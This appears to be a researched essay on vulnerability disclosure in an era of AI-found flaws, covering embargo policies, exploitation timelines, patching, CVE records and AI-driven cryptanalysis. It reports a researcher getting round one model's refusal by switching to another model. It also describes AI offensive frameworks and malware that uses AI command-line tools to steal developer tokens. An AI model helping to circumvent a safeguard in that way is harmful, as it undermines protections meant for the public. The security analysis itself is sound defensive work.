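A finder could also mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it. Stenberg considers this unlikely because finders tend to exaggerate problems and almost never understate them. Under this policy, exaggeration leads to too much secrecy.

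CVE-2026-92392, the dangerous upload flaw from the autumn, shows how the two projects' rules differ. A researcher at Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner and reported it on 15 September. The curl team confirmed it within hours, kept it private and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The kernel's rule, as worded, would have required the finder to treat it as public. curl's criterion is better for a flaw like this, because exposing it early could do far more harm than exposing a minor one. But a flaw's severity does not indicate how soon someone else will find it, and serious flaws attract the most searchers.

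### Shorter deadlines and earlier notice

For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline from 90 days to a target of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. Maintainers who are making progress can request 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. It will normally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

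In the model with 100 searchers, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 raises the chance that the flaw stays secret from 37% to 72%. Users benefit only if a fix is ready by then. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, more than 700 still had no known fix in November. Strict 30- and 45-day deadlines would have made these flaws public months before that. The new policy also includes a commitment to send reports at a pace maintainers can sustain, which would help more than the deadline.

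A case in PHP, the web programming language, shows the risk on both sides. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a timeline from the security company Wiz. On 19 August, Wiz used AI models to find a flaw that let attackers run code on some websites without an account. It reported this and related flaws to PHP's developers on 24 August. They acknowledged the report on 21 September and released fixes on 21 October, 58 days after receiving it.

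*PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division saw attempts to exploit the flaws before they were public. It was unclear whether the attempts worked on real systems, and there is no evidence that the attackers used AI. They may have found the flaws themselves or learned of them through a leak. Either way, 58 days was too long to keep the flaws secret from every attacker.

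A 30-day deadline would have expired on 23 September, two days after PHP's developers first replied, and a 14-day extension would also have run out before the fix. Publishing then would have revealed the flaw to every other attacker before a fix was available. The four weeks without an acknowledgement did more damage than the choice of deadline, and bringing in an outside coordinator after 15 days might have shortened that wait.

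The hashes in Anthropic's public ledger weaken one motive for rushing to publish, the fear of losing credit to somebody else. They do not help two finders discover that they have the same flaw, because the finders will describe it differently and so produce different hashes.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, has kept its 90-day deadline but now also gives the early public notice that FFmpeg's volunteers resented. Tim Willis (2025), of Project Zero, explained that many fixes stall between the upstream developer and the companies that build the code into their products. If those companies know a flaw exists, they can ask for the fix and prepare to ship it. When the upstream developer fixes a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero waits another 30 days so users can install the update.

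Willis argued that the notice would not help attackers because it contains no technical details. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about it. Agents have since become much better at working from hints, so Willis's assurance is now less convincing. Still, the notices are vague. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) lists flaws reported to Apple on 30 October under names such as "Image Frameworks", which leaves attackers a very large amount of code to search.

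### Faster releases

Discussing a patch in public may alert attackers to a flaw before the fix is released. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the OCaml programming language, reported that his website began receiving probes for a flaw about ten minutes after a patch appeared in public for discussion (Willison, 2026). Projects like this normally take a few days to discuss a patch and up to two weeks to release it. Bots try common attacks on websites all the time, so the timing suggests but does not prove that someone was watching the code.

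Madhavapeddy's other test is more worrying for embargoes. Madhavapeddy's agents found the flaw knowing only roughly what it was about, and could have done so well before the patch was public. When Claude Fable refused the task, Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quoted the conclusion that "just the rumour of a security issue" seems to be enough for attackers. This is a single case, and an agent told to expect a flaw may also find a different one or invent one. If the result holds more widely, an embargo fails when anyone leaks the affected component and the general type of flaw, even if the details stay secret.

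According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Madhavapeddy therefore argues for faster patches and releases. This shortens T in the model and helps whether or not the flaw leaks. The main drawback is less time for testing. If Kim is right about Fragnesia, a fix merged within a week of the first report introduced a new flaw.

Some projects might go further and tell users to take the latest development code. Tarreau thinks this would cause more problems than it solves, because developers need a separate place to make risky changes while users stay on a stable version. Fast releases also depend on services outside the project. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received more than 40 security reports in one month, compared with about 20 in the project's first ten years. GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign each CVE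 identifier, so rclone publishes its fixes before the identifiers arrive.

Some security companies instead keep fixes secret for longer. They pool AI-found flaws, develop patches under embargo and deliver them to subscribers or approved partners before telling the public. They argue that attackers can turn a published patch into a working attack within hours. Karan Saini of OpenUK, a British open-source industry group, objects in *Security and Vendor response* that the security of free software would then depend on paid subscriptions and memberships. Everyone else stays exposed until the patches are public, and each additional recipient could leak the flaw or hint at it.

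### Whether the 90-day norm is obsolete

A 90-day embargo is too long for flaws that common tools find easily. The kernel's security team sees duplicate reports on the same day, and Chen reported one half of Dirty Frag nine hours after Kim did. If someone rediscovers a flaw every three days on average, a seven-day embargo has a 10% chance of lasting, and a 90-day embargo has almost none.

Torvalds's claim is much weaker for AI-found flaws in general. By Garrity's count in September, at most about a tenth of the findings Anthropic had reported were known duplicates, no higher than the rates Herr and colleagues measured in 2017. The true rate may be higher, since Anthropic cannot count finders who stay silent. Anthropic was also using a model that few others had, which probably kept duplicates down. Copy Fail is another counterexample, because there was no known rival finder in the 37 days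 between Theori's report and publication, even though the scan had taken only an hour.

Longer embargoes still make sense for flaws that take scarce skill, special equipment or an unreleased model to find. Some of this scarcity is temporary. If only one company's model can find a flaw in March, anyone may be able to find it by autumn, after a comparable model comes out. The embargo should end before that release, but the finder cannot know the date in advance.

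Finders could set better deadlines by testing how easy a flaw is to rediscover. They could run several widely available models on the same code, without hints, and count how often the flaw turns up. If a cheap model finds it in one of the first few attempts, attackers can probably find it too, and the maintainers should release a fix as soon as they have a sound one. If none of the models finds it after many attempts, the case for keeping it secret while the maintainers work on a careful repair is stronger. The test costs little compared with triage, though someone with better tools or more patience could still find a flaw that the models missed.

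When others are likely to find the same flaw, the kernel's seven-day limit on secrecy suits the risk better than a 90-day one. But the seven days start only once a fix exists, so the limit doesn't shorten the weeks an overworked maintainer may need to write one.

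## From a published fix to attacks and installed updates

A computer keeps running the old code until somebody installs the published fix. Publishing the fix makes that computer easier to attack, because anyone can compare the old and new versions and see what changed.

A release usually mixes security fixes with many other changes. Stenberg's notes for curl 8.22.0 list 525 changes to the code and nine fixed vulnerabilities. An attacker comparing two versions must first find the changes that matter, such as a new check on the length of an incoming message. The attacker must then work out what the program did before the check was added, and whether an outsider could have sent it a message that the check now rejects. Open-source projects make this easier by publishing each change separately, usually with a note on its purpose. For most commercial software, the attacker can compare only the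 compiled programs, which takes special tools and more patience.

Language models shorten both steps. A model can read hundreds of changes in minutes, flag those that look like security fixes and draft an input to test each guess. With Dirty Frag, an outsider went from the public fix to a working attack in about two days. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

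### What "minus seven days" measures

*M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, gives the mean time to exploit a flaw as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Mandiant measures from the release of the patch to the first known attack, so a zero-day that attackers used three weeks before its patch counts as −21 days. Articles about AI and security often repeat the 2025 figure, saying that attackers now exploit a flaw seven days before its patch.

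The mean combines zero-days with n-days, and it can fall without any attacker getting faster. Suppose that attackers first use every zero-day 20 days before its patch and every n-day 30 days after:

half zero-days: 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 30 = +5 days

70% zero-days: 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 30 = −5 days

The mean drops by ten days, but someone who installs patches promptly has as much time as before. A similar effect probably explains part of the real decline. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, the mean fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five days in 2023, when 97 of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant analysed were zero-days.

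The reason the mean fell below zero is less clear. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so their number did not grow over the period. They may have made up a larger share of the exploited flaws, attackers may have started using them earlier, or investigators may have got better at tracing the first attack. A few zero-days used secretly for a year would also lower the mean considerably. Recent years also look faster than they will once the data are complete, because a flaw disclosed in 2025 and first attacked in 2027 is not yet included.

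Patches can still help even when the mean is negative. At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver business software before SAP released a patch in April 2025, and Mandiant tracked six more groups that began afterwards. A customer who installed the patch at once would have been safe from those six. But installing a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so customers also have to check for earlier break-ins. That can be difficult because many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, and Mandiant found intruders who had stayed for nearly 400.

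The figure is poor evidence about AI and reveals little about open-source code in particular. Kutscher (2026), introducing Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* report, did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators encountered most often in 2025 were in commercial products from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Four of the attack campaigns Mandiant listed did use a flaw in open-source software, CVE-2025-55182 in the web library React.

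### How soon attackers use a published fix

Anyone deciding how quickly to install updates needs separate figures for n-days. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports the clearest breakdown, which covers the 41 n-days Mandiant recorded for 2023.

| Time since the patch | Share of the exploited n-days already under attack | Number out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12% | about 5 |
| 1 week | 29% | about 12 |
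| 1 month | 56% | about 23 |
| 6 months | 95% | 39 |

Someone who installed every patch within a week would have done so before the first known attack in about seven cases out of ten. The true share may be lower, because victims often don't disclose when an attack began, and CPO Magazine notes that some of the dates are estimates. The sample is also small, and it predates agents that can write working attacks, so the share of early attacks has probably risen since.

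Organisations generally take much longer than a week to repair a known flaw. Claw Times, a small news site, cites a 2025 report by the security company Edgescan in which the average repair time for known high- or critical-severity flaws was 74 days. Attackers had begun exploiting well over half of the 2023 n-days within that time. According to the same article, large companies never repair 45% of flaws, and the average repair time cannot include those.

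Attackers ignore nearly all vulnerabilities. The CVE list gained roughly 29,000 records in 2023, and Mandiant's 138 exploited flaws come to about 0.5% of that. *Time to next exploit* (Robinson, 2025), a study for the security company WithSecure, found that a vulnerability that attackers later exploited appeared every two days between January and May 2025. More than a hundred CVE records appeared each day, so the exploited share was also under 1%. The share that attackers ever exploit must be higher, because no company sees every attack and some flaws are first attacked years later. But Mandiant would have had to miss nine out of ten exploited flaws for the 2023 share to reach 5%.

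Installing only the fixes for those few flaws would save a lot of work, if anyone could identify them in advance. Publicity is a poor predictor of which flaws attackers will use. Attackers are not known to have used 72% of the flaws from 2023 that had a published attack or demonstration, or 58% of those that received press coverage. How hard a flaw is to exploit and what the attacker gains seem to matter more. Attackers quickly exploited a simple mistake in WooCommerce Payments, an add-on for WordPress sites, once a working attack was public. They took much longer to exploit a memory error in Fortinet's security appliances, even though published attacks appeared immediately, because they also had to get past several layers of protection.

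That second kind of delay is the most likely to shrink. Fortinet's customers gained time because the attack took skilled, patient work, which agents can increasingly do.

Flaws also stay useful to attackers after they are disclosed. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes a finding by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that attackers have most success with a vulnerability in the two years after its disclosure. It then becomes less useful as people update or replace their systems.

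### Distributions and older versions

The number of fixes alone makes backporting difficult for Linux distributions. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, although experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. At that rate, a distribution that ships a three-year-old kernel has to decide more than thirty times a day whether its older code contains a flaw and whether the fix will work there.

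Some projects maintain older versions themselves. curl's developers offer "Rock-solid curl", older release branches that receive security fixes but no new features. When 8.22.0 came out, the patched branches were due a few days later, so people on an older branch had to wait while the nine fixes were public. For 8.23.0, which repaired the high-severity upload flaw, the team planned to release the patched branches on the same day. Paying customers can have fixes backported to any version.

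Companies that build curl into their products decide when to update it. Apple has included curl in every version of its desktop operating system since September 2001. The curl release it ships is never very recent, but Stenberg judges that Apple has kept up "reasonably well". The curl project has no working contact with Apple and cannot get it to update faster.

### The power company's libcurl file

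In 2026, IT staff at a very large American power infrastructure company asked the curl team for help replacing a file called libcurl.dll with the latest version. The file was in a Windows system folder, and their vulnerability scanner had matched it to several publicly known flaws.

Stenberg had to refuse. Thousands of Windows applications use libcurl, and many install their own copy. Microsoft also supplies curl with Windows, but builds the library into the program, so this separate file had to come from another application. Only the people who had built the file knew which options they had chosen, and a replacement with different options would probably crash the application or make it behave unpredictably.

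Stenberg advised the company to find out which running program had loaded the file and then ask that program's maker for an update. This can fail if the program runs only once a month, its maker has closed, or the maker does not know that the product contains curl.

The company was fortunate that its scanner could detect the file. When a developer builds libcurl directly into an application, there is no separate file to find, and a simple scanner may miss the old code. A single computer can hold several copies of libcurl, of different ages and with different flaws, and updating one doesn't update the others.

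### Appliances and unsupported software

Routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways are often the last machines to receive a fix. Mandiant found that they run for long periods without a restart, that their owners delay patches, and that some organisations leave them out of vulnerability management. An update can interrupt the whole network, so owners have to plan for downtime. Most of these devices cannot run ordinary security software, so break-ins are hard to notice. Attackers can therefore keep using the same n-days and have less need to find new flaws.

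Software that its maker no longer supports may never get a fix. If the current version and an abandoned one share a flaw, the published fix helps attackers exploit the abandoned version without protecting its users. Those users can replace the software, disconnect it from the internet or pay someone to backport the fix. Statistics can overlook them. For example, Mandiant excluded end-of-life products from its definition of a zero-day, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on a Google security forum.

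### Fixes that never reach a release

Some users install every update and still miss a fix because the project repaired its main development branch but never copied the change into the version that people download. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, described these cases, which he calls backport gaps, to Bressers (2026) in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*.

Nisimi's method searches the public history of a project's code for changes on the main branch that fix a vulnerability, then checks whether the latest release includes them. The most serious vulnerabilities were also the easiest to find, because the commit message often cited the number of a GitHub security advisory. In those cases the maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and anyone who read the history could tell.

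Nisimi blames how projects manage releases. Backporting is largely manual, since only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Small teams tend to put their time into features. Some projects have a system that automatically copies a change when a maintainer labels it, but maintainers forget the label or the system does not work properly.

An automated scan now posts new cases to a chat channel. Nisimi put the results "in the thousands" and said they include serious flaws in popular projects. That is a rough count of missing fixes, and attackers may be able to use far fewer of them. A release may lack a fix because it never had the flaw or because the maintainers repaired it in a different way. Orca also sells security products and benefits from attention to the problem. But even if nine in ten of the results were harmless, hundreds of releases would have a flaw whose fix is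 already public.

Backport gaps are worse for users than an ordinary delay. GitHub and Microsoft's pilot had 41 fixes waiting for a release in mid-November, but the maintainers would probably ship them eventually. With a backport gap, the maintainers believe they have already delivered the fix, so nobody is working on it. A vulnerability scanner may also miss the gap if the advisory lists the release as fixed. The search that attackers can use to find these gaps is also easy for defenders to run, and a project could run it before every release.

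### What the autumn 2026 attacks involved

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (NCSC, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026, described in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let a model carry out much of an attack. Developers built these frameworks for authorised security tests. The most prominent framework was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October.

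The NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, both mistakes by the organisation that no upstream fix could correct. The agency described the frameworks as fast, thorough and low-cost. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. Some of the reported rise may therefore reflect how visible these attacks are, while quieter ones go uncounted.

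The FBI issued a broader warning on 5 December, saying that attackers had run AI-assisted campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). It did not name the victims or the groups responsible. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

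Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI also published 102 internet addresses to help defenders recognise the activity. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of the warning, *FBI* (2026). Artex is open-source software released in July, and attackers were using it by August. It disappeared from GitHub on 8 October. Between June and late November, researchers found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, 90% of which they first saw after that disappearance. Some belong to security researchers and authorised testers, so the number is not a count of attackers.

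These accounts are good evidence that attacks using known methods have become faster and cheaper. They are weak evidence that attackers are exploiting flaws that AI finds in open-source code, because the reported details cover tools and targets and do not link any incident to such a flaw. Some attacks could still have used one, since old libraries that nobody has updated are also a familiar weakness. Attackers did exploit the PHP flaws that Wiz found in open-source software, but there is no sign that AI was involved.

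The advice for someone running a server is much the same either way. NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) had already urged organisations in May 2026 to get ready for many more updates. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by 1 December the agency wanted them to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours. Reducing exposure also helps with zero-days and with the unidentified copies that nobody can update. Even fast patching covers only part of the danger, since attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 32% of the cases from 2025 where Mandiant could tell how they entered.

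### The risks of updating faster

Patching within hours is realistic for phones and web browsers, which download updates automatically. Many Linux distributions can install security fixes the same way. Automatic updating removes the slowest step, a person deciding to act, and it works for people who have never heard of the flaw. But a bad update can also reach everyone before anybody has looked at it.

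A supplier can also ship a harmful update by accident. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Suppliers can limit such damage by updating a small share of machines first and watching for failures before continuing. When the update fixes a serious flaw, this leaves the last machines exposed for longer, but one or two days is a short delay compared with the 74 days that repairs take on average.

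Malicious updates are harder to guard against because they are designed to look normal. The Shai-Hulud attack of September 2025 compromised more than 500 packages on npm by stealing developers' credentials and using them to publish infected versions. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes another supply-chain attack, in which a program called QUIETVAULT used AI command-line tools already on a victim's computer to search for the tokens that identify a developer to other services. With the right token, an attacker can publish an update under the developer's name.

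Waiting to install new versions can protect people from releases that contain malicious code. In 2024, somebody who had spent about two years winning the trust of the maintainer of xz, a compression tool, hid a back door in two new versions. Linux distributions that adopt new versions quickly had already included them when a developer noticed something odd. Most stable distributions had not, so their users were not exposed.

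Some package managers now let developers refuse any version younger than a set number of days. The delay works only if somebody examines the new version in the meantime, and it leaves users vulnerable for longer when the update is a security fix. By the time they updated, users who waited a week would have been exposed to 29% of the n-days that attackers exploited in 2023, and users who waited a day to 12%.

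A sensible compromise is to delay ordinary updates by a few days and install security fixes at once. An attacker could then label a malicious release a security fix, so immediate installation should require evidence that the attacker can't produce with a stolen developer account, such as an advisory that a second organisation has confirmed. Updaters would need those confirmations within hours, far sooner than rclone's maintainer was getting CVE identifiers.

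## Vulnerability records, protocols and cryptography that everyone shares

Delays in issuing CVE identifiers are one sign of strain in the public vulnerability records, which security teams use to learn what they need to fix. After a CNA publishes a record on the CVE list, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) copies it into the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NVD analysts then "enrich" it with a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. Vulnerability scanners compare such lists with the software on a computer and report any matches.

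People do the slow parts of this work. The CNA has to judge whether a bug deserves a record, and an NVD analyst has to translate the description into exact product names and version ranges. Without those names and ranges, a scanner that relies on the NVD has nothing to match against installed software, and an administrator may take the absence of a warning to mean that the computer is safe.

### The US database stops enriching everything

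CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NVD analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024. *As the NVD scales back CVE enrichment*, by the scanner maker Tenable, reports that more than 40,000 CVEs were published in 2025. If the first quarter's growth lasted all year, 2026 would bring at least 53,000, about 11,000 more than the analysts enriched in 2025.

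AI explains only part of this growth. Most of it came before agents could reliably find flaws without help, and some came from changes in who assigns identifiers. The Linux kernel project, for example, became a CVE Numbering Authority in 2024 and has since given an identifier to almost any fix that might affect security.

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. It now gives priority to flaws attackers are already using, software the US government uses and software it classes as critical. Other records still appear in the database, marked as lowest priority. NIST moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's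 *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Attackers use so few flaws that these priorities make sense, but NIST concedes they may miss some dangerous ones. A little-known library inside thousands of products might get no attention until someone attacks it. Underhill (2026) warned in *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* that security teams also have to rely more on scores from CNAs, which vary in quality. Tenable says it keeps its own database and does not depend on the NVD for scores or checks. Users of free scanners that draw directly on the NVD probably lose the most.

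The CVE list has a different weakness, its dependence on one government for funding. On 15 April 2025 MITRE, which runs the programme under a US contract, warned that its funding would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment. The programme survived, and MITRE was still settling disputes in June 2026.

The scare encouraged people to build alternatives. Some members of the CVE board announced a non-profit foundation to take over the programme. In May 2025 the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened a European database that assigns its own identifiers to flaws and links them to CVEs. CIRCL, a computer emergency centre in Luxembourg, started GCVE, a decentralised scheme whose members issue identifiers without asking a central body. These efforts would keep some records available if American funding stopped. They do less to relieve the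 shortage of analysts, and giving one flaw several identifiers can cause the kind of confusion CVE was created to end.

### Refusing to issue a CVE

Issuing fewer CVEs for trivial flaws would reduce everyone's work, but a project that refuses one may have to defend its decision. The curl team doesn't assign CVEs to problems it informally calls "lower than LOW". By mid-2026 it had published 57 CVEs as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and faced one dispute, over one such problem, a certificate check that mishandled names beginning with a dot.

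MITRE contacted the team about the appeal on 10 February 2026, then asked again for the team's reasons on 28 May and 15 June. According to daniel.haxx.se, the team gave much the same answer each time and linked to the same public discussion. MITRE upheld the refusal on 24 June, 134 days after its first message.

Three short replies are little work for one bug, but appeals could grow along with reports, because a finder loses almost nothing by appealing and gains a credited CVE if the appeal succeeds. In November curl classed 36 of OSS Scanner's findings as ordinary bugs. If the finder had contested all of them and MITRE had asked three times about each, curl's team would have had to write 108 replies. A tired maintainer may find it easier to issue the CVE, which passes the work on to security teams around the world.

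### A few libraries encrypt most connections

Some flaws deserve the work that a CVE creates, especially those in the software that handles naming, routing and encryption. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address, and routing software directs traffic between networks. Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts a connection and checks who is at the other end. TLS code is easy to get wrong, so most programmers use one of a few libraries.

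OpenSSL is one of the most widely used cryptography libraries, and AI tools have found flaws in it since 2024. That year Google had a model write fuzzing harnesses, one of which exposed CVE-2024-9143, a low-severity memory error that had probably been there for two decades. In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed twelve vulnerabilities that the security company AISLE had found with its AI system. The most serious, CVE-2025-15467, was a memory error in code that reads encrypted messages, such as some secure email. A malicious message could crash the program reading it and might let an attacker take control of that program.

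Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview also found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, all of them mistakes in implementing the algorithms.

The reach of such a flaw depends on how many programs share the faulty code. The internet research company Netcraft estimated that Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, exposed about half a million secure websites. Their owners had to replace keys and certificates as well as update OpenSSL, because attackers might already have copied the secret keys. Using a variety of libraries limits the damage. For example, curl can use any of several TLS libraries, and its disputed certificate bug affected only copies built with OpenSSL, related libraries or Windows' own library.

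### Weaknesses in the design

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found an easy way to feed false addresses to DNS servers, using a weakness in the protocol itself. The makers of DNS software prepared updates in secret and released them together that July. The updates made the attack much harder, but DNS servers still accepted unsigned answers. The fuller remedy, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures to those answers, but most domain names still do not use it.

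Replacing a method takes coordination because both ends of a connection must support the same one. A server that accepts only the new method locks out older devices, while one that also accepts the old method may remain open to attack. Operators therefore usually add the new method, wait for others to adopt it and then switch off the old one.

SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, shows how long it can take to replace an encryption algorithm. Public-key cryptography lets two strangers set up a secure connection without first sharing a secret. RSA, the first practical public-key system, dates from 1978. In 2005 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged users to move from RSA to elliptic curves, which need smaller keys. In 2015 it told those who had not yet moved to avoid spending much on doing so. By then it was worried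 that a large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break both systems. It wanted users to prepare for "post-quantum" algorithms, which are designed to resist such attacks. NIST published the first standards for these in 2024.

### An attack on HAWK before anyone used it

In the best-known demonstration of AI codebreaking in July 2026, Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a further post-quantum standard. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Experts had already reviewed HAWK for two years. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The Anthropic researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in the type of mathematics HAWK uses, and mostly helped the model organise its work.

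HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that finding a certain symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but did not know whether anyone could find one. One of the model's agents dismissed the idea too early, and a second found a way to make it work. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected cost of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations:

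2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million times less work

Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which removes much of its appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June, then published the attack and notified NIST's public mailing list on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). No product had adopted HAWK, so no users had to change anything.

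The attack was also easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can run such an attack on a weakened version and see whether it recovers the key. Smaller improvements are harder to verify. Mythos Preview sped up an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, by 200 to 800 times. The attack worked only on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, so AES itself is still safe. The model found this improvement in about a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

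### The RSA records of September

RSA is secure only while nobody can split a very large public number into its two prime factors. Since 2020, the largest number publicly factored in RSA's standard challenges had been 829 bits. PostQuantum.com reports that Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026 using the company's Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September using Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

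These records came from better engineering and did not reveal a new weakness in RSA. For the best known factoring method, the work needed for a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this estimate, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit record, and a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much. Weis said many organisations with large stocks of data-centre processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. This method is still far from being able to break the usual 2,048-bit keys.

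### The statement of 5 December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI's next discoveries did affect cryptography in use. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of sensitive US government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some current systems (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026).

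The companies told the US government first. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, but would not name them. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing too. The joint statement does not mention telling the maintainers of open-source cryptographic libraries.

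Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weaknesses.

Outsiders tried to infer the rest from the NSA's advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) noted that the agency told operators to look for all of its standard elliptic curves except the two largest, but still accepted RSA as a stopgap. He concluded that 256-bit curves, which protect most connections that lack post-quantum encryption, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, objected that NSA guidance from 2025 had already specified the same alternatives, so the new advice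 would include them even without an attack. Prince advised people to assume that RSA was affected as well. The Financial Times later reported that the discoveries do not break RSA-2048, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

Hurst is right that the list of algorithms cannot settle the question. Valsorda also pointed out that the NSA now accepts a method that combines old and new cryptography, which it used to discourage, but this shows only that the agency is in a hurry.

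People trust open cryptographic standards because anyone can try to break them and publish the result. In this case, most users must take the word of two companies and two governments that a weakness exists and is not urgent. The weakness has no public CVE record, so scanners cannot look for it. Library maintainers who have not been briefed cannot tell which default setting to change first. Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography, which makes it harder for honest researchers to repeat the work.

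The companies could prove their claim without publishing the method, for example by recovering the secret key from a public test challenge. But this would still reveal which algorithm is weak, and Madhavapeddy's experience with OCaml in August suggests that a hint can be enough for someone with a capable model to find the flaw. Some secrecy is therefore reasonable while the most important systems switch algorithms.

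The weakness is unlikely to stay secret for the whole migration. If ten other groups are searching and each has a 1% chance of finding it in any 90-day period, the formula for how long an embargo lasts gives a 79% chance that it stays secret until the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved their own systems. The chance falls to 19% by the end of 2030, Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems. Both inputs are guesses, but two companies have already found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not said whether they found the same ones.

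### Disclosing a flaw that nobody can patch

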